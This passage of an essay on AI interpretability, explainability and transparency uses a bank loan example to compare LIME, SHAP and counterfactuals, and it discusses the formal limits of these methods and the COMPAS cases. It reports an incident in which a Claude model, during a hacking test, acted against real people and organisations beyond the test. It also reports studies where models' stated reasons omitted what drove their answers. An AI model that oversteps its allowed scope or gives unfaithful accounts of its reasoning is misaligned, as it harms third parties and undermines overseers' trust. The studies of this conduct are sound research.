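To learn a rule list from data, a program collects conditions that apply to enough past borrowers to be worth considering. It then looks for the ordered list with the lowest total of errors plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is equivalent to 1% of cases, an extra rule is added only if it reduces errors by more than 1% of cases. The quick method picks the best first rule, sets aside the borrowers it covers and repeats, but it can miss better combinations. A more thorough search discards whole groups of lists once it can prove that none of them beats the best one so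 far. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests provably minimal decision trees produced by a method of this second kind. An auditor with the same data, conditions and penalty could confirm that the bank's list was the best available, although someone still has to choose the penalty.

### Looking inside large networks

Kim and Doshi-Velez accept that neural networks do much better than other models at tasks such as recognising images, but are hard to interpret. The same is true of the language models behind chatbots. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore try to work out what a trained network does by studying its internal calculations. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

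Researchers record activations, the numbers that a network's units (or neurons) produce as it processes an input. They then switch off or alter some of them and see whether the output changes. A circuit is a group of components that carry out a task together. One well-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the bank, Tom gave a form to". Some components detect that "Tom" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy "Ann" to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts such work as real progress but notes that most of the detailed analyses of circuits concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests.

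In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for tracing circuits in much larger models. Its researchers built a more readable substitute for part of the network and used it to draw graphs of the steps that led to an output. The method produced readable graphs for only about 35% of prompts, according to *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026). Even those graphs had gaps, because the substitute missed some of the calculation and did not model attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. The graphs also need interpreting, which *ADAG* (2026) automates by grouping the components, using one language model to describe each group and another to score the descriptions. A forum that relied on the result would also have to trust those two models.

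Some of the most optimistic results come from late 2026 and concern single neurons. Many researchers had given up on studying neurons individually because they seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October, Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He looked separately at the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation in the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimated that about 90% of these sides had one main function and that only 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls the new claim a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one function.

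Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on a related model. For each word or part of a word, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the network they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. The researchers could also use the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off.

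These numbers are impressive, but they describe neurons rather than decisions. The remaining 7.8% of activations amounted to 320 neurons per layer for each word or part of a word. A twenty-word passage would therefore involve at least 6,400 activations in a single layer, and the network has many layers. The work makes large networks more decomposable than most researchers expected, but it does not make them simulatable. Larger models may be even harder to simulate. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post by inneratom-ai (2026), compared 23 open models and found that larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In one family, the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons for each word or part of a word as the smallest.

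Some independent evidence supports the optimists. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model state a fact wrongly, though most of those neurons had some connection to the fact.

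According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still a mystery to researchers. His figure and Cammarata's 90% are probably both defensible, since a researcher can name what most neurons respond to without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

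All of this work requires access to the network's parameters and enough computing power to run the network while recording and altering its activations. The neuron studies used models that anyone can download. With a closed model, only the developer and people it gives this access can do such work. A bank that pays to send applications to a software company's model and receives scores back could not, and neither could the bank's regulator unless it could compel the company to cooperate.

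### Who has used the findings

So far the main users of interpretability research have been the companies that build the models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team used to aim at fully understanding neural networks but now gives more weight to safety work that is useful in the near term. That work includes investigating incidents, where the question is often why a model acted as it did.

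In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute and Anthropic each investigated, and they published their findings together in October.

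The government investigators mostly studied the model from the outside. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and analysed the model's actions and reasoning. The model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Evidence from inside the network might help show whether the stated reasons influenced the attacks, but the developer is in the best position to collect it. Lindsey lists Anthropic's study of the incident among those the interpretability team has invested in. If the public gets this kind of evidence, it therefore comes from the company whose conduct is in question.

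Banks have also begun to apply these methods to their own AI systems. In the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two Barclays analysts discuss a way to monitor AI through its internal workings. This could help a bank prepare an account of its AI, but someone else would still need to be able to question that account.

No court, regulator or ombudsman appears to have decided a case on evidence from inside a large network, and outside reviewers may not have the access needed to produce such evidence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked from that report alone and that Anthropic could have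 vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic did neither. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators.

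## Explainability: accounts given after the fact

People who cannot look inside a model can often still run it, change the inputs and see how the score changes. Most post hoc explanation methods need no more access than this, so they work on almost any model, including a neural network that nobody can follow. The points table from the loan example is useful for trying them because anyone can check the results by hand. The refused applicant has two missed payments, four years in her job and debts equal to 35% of her income. She scored 24 and needed 40.

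### Local surrogates

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The best-known method for building one is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented as a faithful way to explain any classifier. For the loan, a program would do the following:

1. Invent many applicants who resemble the real one by varying her inputs at random.
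2. Run the bank's model on each of them and record the scores.
3. Fit a weighted sum, g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, that makes the average of (g(x) − f(x))² as small as possible, where f(x) is the bank's score.
4. Report the weights as the explanation.

If the invented applicants all have debts between 31% and 39% of income, the surrogate recovers part of the table exactly: −15 for each missed payment and +1 for each year in the job. It gives debts a weight of zero because nobody in the sample crosses the 30% line.

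Suppose the program spreads debts evenly between 25% and 45%. Because it has to fit a straight line to a step, each percentage point of debt appears to lower the score by about 0.56 points. The applicant would conclude that cutting her debts from 35% to 31% would gain her two points, but it would gain her nothing. Cutting them to 29% would gain her ten points, but the surrogate predicts about three.

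A LIME explanation depends on how wide a neighbourhood the program samples. Mittelstadt describes such approximations as accurate only for a "slice" of the model, with a trade-off between the simplicity of the surrogate and the size of the slice. On a complicated model, a new random sample can also produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among the sources of uncertainty that LIME users should not overlook.

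### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and the average score of some comparison group. The attribution for input j is

Φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out j. The value v(S) is the average score when the program fixes the inputs in S at the applicant's values and takes the rest from the comparison group. The fraction gives every order of adding the inputs equal weight.

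Suppose the comparison group is all of the bank's applicants, who average 0.5 missed payments and 5 points for time in the job. Of these applicants, 60% get the extra ten points for low debts. Their mean score is 50 − 7.5 + 5 + 6 = 53.5. Fixing missed payments at two lowers the mean to 31, so missed payments get −22.5. The inputs in a points table do not interact, so the drop is the same whatever order the program adds them in. Time in the job gets 4 − 5 = −1, and debts get 0 − 6 = −6. The three numbers add up to −29.5, the difference between the mean of 53.5 and the applicant's score of 24.

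The bank could instead compare her with a borderline applicant who has one missed payment, five years in the job and high debts, and who scores exactly 40. The attributions are then −15, −1 and 0. The attribution for debts is 0 because both people have high debts. Both sets of attributions are correct, but they explain her score relative to different baselines.

Interactions between inputs make attributions harder to use. A model might take off 12 extra points only when an applicant has both missed payments and high debts. If the attribution compares this applicant with someone who has neither problem, it assigns 6 of those points to each input, because each is added last in half of the possible orders. But fixing either problem would restore all 12 points.

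SHAP, the most popular way of applying Shapley values to models, owes some of its authority to a proof. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee showed that only one additive method has three desirable properties: the attributions add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's attribution never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. The proof establishes how to divide the difference between a model's output and the average output for a comparison group, but it doesn't establish which comparison group to use.

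It also leaves open how to fill in the missing inputs. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two common choices. The interventional version draws the missing values from everyone in the comparison group, while the observational version draws them only from people who share the applicant's fixed values. If people with two missed payments tend to have high debts, the observational version will attribute part of the effect of debts to missed payments.

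### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions under European data protection law. The program searches for an alternative applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real one, x:

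minimise distance(x, x′) subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

The refused applicant needs 16 more points, and she can get them in several ways.

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| One missed payment fewer and one more year in the job | 40 |
| One missed payment fewer and debts below 30% of income | 49 |
| No missed payments | 54 |
| Debts below 30% of income and six more years in the job | 40 |

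Which record is closest depends on how the program measures distance. If it counts changed inputs, a record with no missed payments is closest, because only one input changes. If it uses straight-line distance and treats one missed payment and one year in the job as equal steps, a record with one fewer missed payment and one more year in the job is closer.

The best counterfactual also depends on what the applicant wants to do with it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting a past one. For recourse, the applicant needs changes that she can make. She cannot undo a missed payment, so her surest plan is to reduce her debts and wait six years. But this plan treats the inputs as independent, when changing one can affect another. For example, a better-paid job would bring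 her debts below 30% of her income sooner but reset her years in the job to zero.

To contest the refusal, she needs to know whether the bank relied on something wrong or forbidden. One of the missed payments is the stranger's, so the first row of the table is useful to her because it shows that correcting the record alone will not be enough.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it sounds reasonable to the person who receives it, without being faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the output. If the bank wrote that the applicant had not been in her job long enough, she might well believe it, since lenders often care about job stability. But the explanation would not be faithful, because ten years in the job would have raised her score only to 30.

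An explanation can be faithful to a model and still sound outrageous. If a model marks people down for shopping at a discount store, a faithful explanation has to mention the store. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) makes the same point about discrimination, noting that an explanation that correctly shows a model's bias is still faithful. Asking applicants whether they found their explanation letters convincing therefore doesn't measure whether the letters were faithful.

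An explanation can also be faithful but give almost no information, like "your score was below the cut-off". Suppose a regulator knows only that the bank's model is a decision tree. The applicant's score rules out some trees, and an explanation of the score may rule out more. Günther and colleagues propose calling the explanation informative only if it leaves a less complex set of trees than the score alone does. They use a standard measure of complexity, which is how well a set of functions can fit random noise.

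Popular methods often fail this test. SHAP explanations are not informative about decision trees in general, but they are if the regulator already knows that the tree is shallow. Counterfactuals are not informative about smooth functions in general, but they are if there is a known limit on how fast the score can change. Developers could also vouch that an explanation holds for a whole region around the applicant. A bank should therefore send explanations with a guarantee about the model, such as a promise that more missed payments never raise a score.

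### Disagreement between methods

The methods have already produced several accounts of one refusal, from a model that fits on an index card.

| Method | Missed payments | Time in the job | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, narrow sample | −15 each | +1 per year | 0 |
| Surrogate, wide sample | −15 each | +1 per year | −0.56 per percentage point |
| Shapley, average applicant | −22.5 | −1 | −6 |
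| Shapley, borderline applicant | −15 | −1 | 0 |
| One counterfactual | One fewer | One more year | No change |

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because a weight per year and a comparison with an average person are different quantities. But an applicant who wants to know whether her debts mattered could be told yes or no.

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they encountered disagreeing explanations of models in their daily work. According to *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), practitioners then have little concrete evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust. The paper proposes training models so that different explainers agree more often. This would reduce some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

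### Formal limits

More careful engineering cannot remove all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the comparison cases. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a comparison case to the real one.

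Suppose the applicant wants to use an attribution to find out whether a small increase in some input would raise or lower her score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any test based on the attribution alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Both are worst-case rates across the models the bank might be using. If the test catches falling scores at least 80% of the time whatever the model, it will mislabel some models with rising scores at least 80% of the time, so it does no better than random guessing.

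The proof relies on the comparison group. Suppose the score rises near the applicant in one model and falls in another. Complete methods compare her score with an average that includes people very unlike her. If the models are flexible, scores for those people can be changed without affecting any scores near her, until both models give her the same attribution. The points table shows a mild version of the problem. When she is compared with the borderline applicant, her debts have an attribution of zero, although getting them below 30% would add ten points.

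The theorem does not apply to linear models, and a worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each, computed attributions for 20 cases per network and checked them against what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing at finding both which way to change an input and which inputs mattered. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images no method did much better than guessing. They advise deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary.

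*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some models no attribution method can both point applicants towards a change that would help and give similar explanations to similar applicants. For example, a model might approve people at either end of a scale and refuse those in the middle. Refused applicants should move towards the nearer end, so those left of centre need the opposite advice from those right of centre. If the advice changes smoothly from one to the other, someone in between gets none.

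*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) shows that an explanation clearly simpler than the model it explains must be wrong for at least one input. The paper measures the complexity K(f) of a model f as the length of the shortest program that reproduces its output for every input. An explanation g is clearly simpler than f if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a small constant. If such an explanation agreed with f on every input, the program for g would also reproduce f, and K(f) could not be the length of the shortest one.

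This is true but weaker than it sounds. The one mistake might be about an applicant who will never exist. A network with billions of parameters may also have an exact description much shorter than its list of parameters. Rao himself shows that local explanations can be much simpler than the model and still accurate over the region they cover.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the argument. Leaving out small terms, they prove that

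log-perplexity + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the task

The complexity of a task is the average amount of information that the right output contains beyond the input. If a task is complex and a model predicts the right outputs well (that is, with low perplexity), a completely faithful explanation has to be long, and people cannot take in very long explanations. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should expect incomplete explanations and ask for the parts that matter. That seems sensible, but someone still has to decide which parts matter.

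### Whether the decision was wrong

European law requires much less than a completely faithful explanation. Under the AI Act, people affected by certain high-risk systems can ask for the "main elements" of a decision. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which began to apply in November 2026, entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) argued that companies may comply with such laws and still tell people almost nothing useful. The article drew on several recent papers, including one by a Polish legal scholar and one apparently by Freiesleben, Meding and König.

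In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), the legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls much technical explanation a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance without real effect. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion and what justifies it, and argues that consumers need the justification. The credit directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information that is proportionate to the loan. Under his approach, the bank would have to show that deducting 15 points for each missed payment meets that standard.

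Justification fits accountability well because it makes the bank defend its conduct. But a justification alone could hide the actual basis for the decision. The bank might cite missed payments as the reason for the refusal when the model had relied on the discount store. Górski's reading of the right to explanation partly avoids this problem because it includes technical explanation as well as legal justification.

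Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that popular explanation methods cannot establish that a particular decision was wrong. Let p(x) be the true probability that a loan applicant with records x will repay, and let τ be the bank's approval threshold. The correct decision, given those records, is to approve if p(x) > τ. The bank doesn't know p, so it uses the model's estimate, and its records may also be wrong.

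Suppose a LIME explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chances, which seems absurd to her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition is right and the surrogate fits well, the explanation shows only that the bank's model gives a wrong estimate for someone similar to her. Or suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that the bank would have approved a nearly identical person. If the two should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. Most models make errors somewhere, so this is weak evidence about her own case.

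They suggest three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision by the bank's own standards:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers make arbitrary choices in training, and different choices can give different decisions. If 70 of 100 equally well-supported models refuse the applicant and 30 approve her, at least 30% of them must be wrong about her, whatever the right answer is. So the chance that the bank's model is wrong is at least about 30%, unless the bank has reason to think its model is better than the others.
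- **Incorrect records.** She can prove that a missed payment is not hers and ask for the score without it.
- **Evidence that the model never considered.** She might show years of rent paid on time, and explain why that makes repayment more likely.

Correcting the record would leave the applicant just below the cut-off, where equally good models might well give her different results. She could then combine the correction with the other two kinds of evidence, an option that no attribution would have shown her.

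The argument depends on accepting the bank's goals and does not cover objections to discrimination, for which a counterfactual can be strong evidence. If the bank would have approved the same applicant had she been a man, she does not need to show that she would have repaid. Huang and Grote also distinguish enough evidence to start a review from enough evidence to reverse a decision, and they define contestability by the lower standard.

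A person affected by a decision still needs the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote give the example of a model that would have decided differently about a black woman if she had been a white man, but not if she had been a white woman or a black man. Checking every combination of ten forbidden characteristics, each with one alternative, would take 1,023 counterfactuals, so they propose letting people test a limited number they choose themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend much the same thing, and it may be the most useful practical idea in either paper.

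### Language models that state their reasons

A language model can write out reasons for its decisions. A bank that used one to assess applications could ask it for a decision and a paragraph of explanation, and the paragraph would probably be easier to read than a list of Shapley values. However, nothing in the way the model generates text guarantees that the stated reasons produced the decision.

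Researchers can test this by changing something in the input and checking whether the stated reasons mention it. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but a bank could run the same kind of test on a current one by adding the discount store to an application and checking whether the decision changes while the explanation stays the same.

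In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects the reasons that models give. They trained one copy of each of three open models (9 to 12 billion parameters) on 2,894 examples of everyday norms about fairness and cheating, and another copy on inverted versions of those norms. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas, half about an assistant that discovers a user's secret and half about an administrator that discovers favouritism in an appointment. The models trained on inverted norms shifted from talking about safety to justifying their choices by self-interest. Instructions in the prompt could override the effect of training. The models' stated reasons also diverged systematically from the actions they chose.

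The experiment did not test whether the stated reasons caused the choices. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a forum judges the explanation an actor offers and never sees the actor's inner processes. Even a rationale made up afterwards can help an auditor trace bad behaviour to the training data. That is a fair point about auditing, but courts care whether a witness is telling the truth, and they can cross-examine witnesses and punish those who lie. A model faces no such consequences. If the bank sends the model's paragraph to the applicant, the bank should be accountable for whether it is true.

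### The case against explaining afterwards

The best-known legal critique of post hoc explanation is Babic and Cohen's *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). They argue that such explanations are not unique. Many can fit the same decision, so they are a poor guide to what someone should do next. The explanations are also not sincere, because a separate method produces them and they may not reveal the actual reasons for the decision. Babic and Cohen call such methods "insincere-by-design". Finally, the explanations come after the fact, and since blame usually depends on why someone acted, they cannot tell people whether blame or resentment is justified. Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models where appropriate, and openly accept any loss of accuracy.

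*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) similarly points out that someone who contests a decision by challenging its LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, which a different system built using different logic.

The best reply to Babic and Cohen's objection is probably that accountability does not require the model to have sincere reasons. The bank is the actor, and its emails and minutes record its motives for choosing the model and the cut-off. The applicant needs true statements about how the model's output depends on her data. A counterfactual is such a statement, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Many counterfactuals can be true at once, so their number is not a problem. Huang and Grote do not address the objection directly, but their view supports this reply. They would let an applicant rely on any counterfactual showing that the decision would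 have changed for an improper reason, even if it isn't the closest one.

This reply works for counterfactuals and direct queries but does little for surrogates and attributions. If a letter lists the three largest Shapley values, those values depend on a comparison group that the applicant may never learn about, and they do not show her what would have changed the decision. Babic and Cohen are also right to worry about planning, because a counterfactual describes the model used to refuse her, and the bank may replace that model at any time. She could pay off her debts, stay in her job for six more years and still score below the new model's cut-off.

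## How explanation and interpretation depend on transparency

Anyone who can run the model can easily check a counterfactual explanation, but the loan applicant and her adviser can't run the bank's model. If the bank sends her a false explanation, she needs somebody outside the bank to be able to detect it. This is the main reason to think that explainability and interpretability depend on transparency. But writers disagree about how the three are related, which affects what a bank can claim to have achieved by sending her an explanation.

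### Three maps of the concepts

Williams and colleagues order the three concepts by when they apply, and distinguish information that operators "push" by providing it unprompted from information that outsiders "pull" by asking for it. Transparency comes first and involves pushing. For example, a bank announces that it scores applicants automatically and states which data it uses. Interpretability builds on transparency, because people must be able to understand what the bank has disclosed. (This is broader than the machine-learning sense of the word, which concerns only the model.) Explainability builds on both, because the bank uses some of this understandable information to give an account to a particular person, sometimes at that person's request.

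Someone who chooses what an explanation includes may leave out something important. Williams and colleagues therefore add reviewability, which lets outsiders get the information they need to assess the system themselves. Accountability is the last step, but it shapes the earlier ones because the bank should keep the records a court will need.

In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues conclude from dictionary definitions that "explain" and "interpret" are synonyms. They treat explainability and interpretability as one property and make it part of transparency, which in their account contributes to traceability, auditability and finally accountability. They acknowledge that others arrange the terms differently, such as Waltl and Vogl, who make transparency part of explainability. They consider these differences unimportant, except as a sign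 that the definitions are not settled.

NIST's framework describes transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics that support each other, not as a hierarchy. It does, however, make accountability depend on transparency.

The choice of map matters if the bank sends the applicant a letter of reasons and discloses nothing else.

| Map | How the concepts relate | What the letter counts as |
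|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Each builds on earlier ones | An explanation without the transparency it should rest on |
| Beaudouin and colleagues | Explainability is part of transparency | A form of transparency |
| NIST | Separate properties that support each other | Possibly explainability, without transparency |

On the second map, the bank could claim to have been at least partly transparent, even if nobody outside the bank could check any of the letter. So the differences seem more important than Beaudouin and colleagues suggest. Their definition of transparency as openness to public scrutiny also fits poorly with counting an uncheckable letter as part of transparency.

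Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, trace some of the confusion to different aims. Lawyers see transparency as a means to ends such as accountability, while researchers in explainable AI tend to see it as a technical property worth having for its own sake. Gyevnar and colleagues also argue that interpretability is not the same as explainability. A simple linear model is interpretable to a reasonably skilled user, but its weights would probably mean nothing to a layperson until someone explained them.

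### The dependence argument

The case for putting transparency first can be set out in four premises:

1. For a forum, an explanation is evidence only if someone other than the explainer can check it.
2. Checking it means comparing it with something that the explainer can't simply make up, such as the model's behaviour or records from the time of the decision.
3. Outsiders can make this comparison only if they, or someone acting for them, have access to the model or the records.
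4. Such access is a form of transparency.

So an explanation is evidence for a forum only to the extent that the system is transparent to the forum or someone acting for it.

The first premise may seem too strict, because courts listen to witnesses whose statements nobody can check directly. Suppose the bank's letter says that missed payments cost the applicant 30 points. The letter supports this claim only if the bank would be less likely to send it when the claim is false. Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a ratio:

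P(letter | claim true) / P(letter | claim false)

If nobody can ever check, a bank with something to hide can send the same letter as an honest one. Both kinds of bank then send it with probability 1, so the letter should not change anyone's mind. If the risk of an inspection would stop four out of five banks with something to hide from lying, an honest bank is five times as likely as one of them to send the letter. Someone who had thought the claim as likely to be true as false should then consider it about 83% likely.

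A bank's honesty could also raise the ratio, so the first premise is slightly too strong. But a forum exists partly because people can't rely on the actor's honesty. A real chance of a check is enough to make lying risky, so the argument doesn't require anyone to check every letter.

Some checks don't require access to the model. If the letter mentions two missed payments, the applicant can tell from her bank statements that one of them isn't hers, but not how much it affected the decision.

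Cryptography offers another objection to the third premise. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed ways for an organisation to prove something about its decision rule without revealing the rule. The bank would first publish a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the rule in advance but keeps it hidden. After scoring the applicant, the bank would produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule turns her records into a score of 24. A checker therefore doesn't always need to see the rule, but the bank still has to publish something that others can test, which is a limited form of transparency. The proof also shows only that the bank followed its rule, which could still deduct points for shopping at a discount store.

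Interpretability depends on transparency in a weaker sense. A bank's secret points table is as simple as a published one, and the bank's staff can follow it. Keeping it secret only prevents people outside the bank from benefiting from its simplicity.

### A simple rule in a locked drawer

COMPAS, the tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, may be a real case of this. Its developer, Northpointe (now called Equivant), published a guide that describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five items, including age and history of violence, but kept the weights secret.

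In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The risk-assessment tool COMPAS rated him as high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and that he couldn't test the score's accuracy if its developer wouldn't reveal how it weighed the factors.

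The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into his COMPAS score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It required future reports to warn judges about several of the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its weights. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers, which left the court in much the same position as the defendant.

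Checking the inputs is useful but not enough. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who was denied parole in 2016 despite an almost perfect record of rehabilitation. He found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form but couldn't show how much it had affected his score, because he didn't know the weights. The loan applicant would have the same problem if the bank kept its points table secret.

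Outsiders have tried to reconstruct COMPAS, with limited success. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker analysed scores from Florida and concluded that the tool probably doesn't treat age in the simple linear way that earlier critics had assumed, which anyone with the formula could have checked quickly. They also found people with long criminal records and surprisingly low scores, but couldn't tell whether data errors were to blame.

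A forum doesn't always need the formula. The news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people in Florida, and compared them with later arrests. That was enough to reveal the difference in error rates between Black and white defendants. But the comparison couldn't have explained why Loomis's own score was high. He would have needed to see the formula for that, even if it had been as short as the rules that researchers have since found to be about as accurate.

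### Public weights that nobody can follow

Transparency doesn't guarantee interpretability. Anyone can download an open-weight language model such as Qwen3-32B and inspect all of its parameters, but nobody can follow how they combine to produce an answer.

Public weights are still very useful for checking explanations. Suppose the bank assessed applications using a model with public weights and also published the instructions it gave the model. A journalist could run the applicant's file with and without the discount store and see whether the decision changed, without needing to understand the network. If it did change, and the bank had blamed only the applicant's missed payments in its letter, the journalist would know that the letter was incomplete at best.

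Weights alone would give her much less. They don't reveal the bank's instructions, its cut-off or the records it fed into the model, and the developers of open-weight models often keep their training data private. A forum would also need evidence that the bank had used the downloaded version, because companies often modify open models before using them.

Even a developer with complete access to its own network may be unable to explain fully why the network produced a particular output.

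### Explanations from a sealed system

Now suppose that the bank keeps everything secret and that the applicant shops at the discount store. The bank sends her a letter based on the familiar points table, but it might really be using the hidden table below.

| | Table in the letter | Hidden table |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 50 | 50 |
| Each missed payment | −15 | −5 |
| Shopping at the discount store | 0 | −20 |
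| Each year in the current job, up to 10 | +1 | +1 |
| Debts below 30% of income | +10 | +10 |
| **Her score** | **24** | **24** |
| With one missed payment fewer | 39 | 29 |
| If she shopped elsewhere | 24 | 44 |
| With low debts and six more years in the job | 40 | 40 |

Both tables give her a score of 24, so she can't tell from the score which one the bank used. Under the hidden table, she would have received the loan if she had shopped elsewhere. An auditor who could run the model just once, with one missed payment instead of two, would find that the letter was false, because the result would be 29, not 39.

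Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, thought these could avoid much of the dispute over access. A counterfactual can help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without conveying how the model works inside. It's also short enough for a layperson to read. And because it reveals so little about the model, a bank has less reason to object that it would expose trade secrets or other people's data.

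This argument is strong, especially for neural networks, whose internal workings would be no use to most applicants. Wachter and colleagues also accept that counterfactuals don't supply the statistical evidence needed to find discrimination, and that they may be insufficient where people need to know how a system functions or why it follows a certain rule.

But counterfactuals are only a substitute for seeing inside the model, and the bank can invent them unless someone can run the model to check. A true counterfactual can also mislead. The last row of the table shows that low debts and six more years in the job would bring the applicant to 40 under either table. A bank using the hidden table could truthfully tell her this without mentioning the store.

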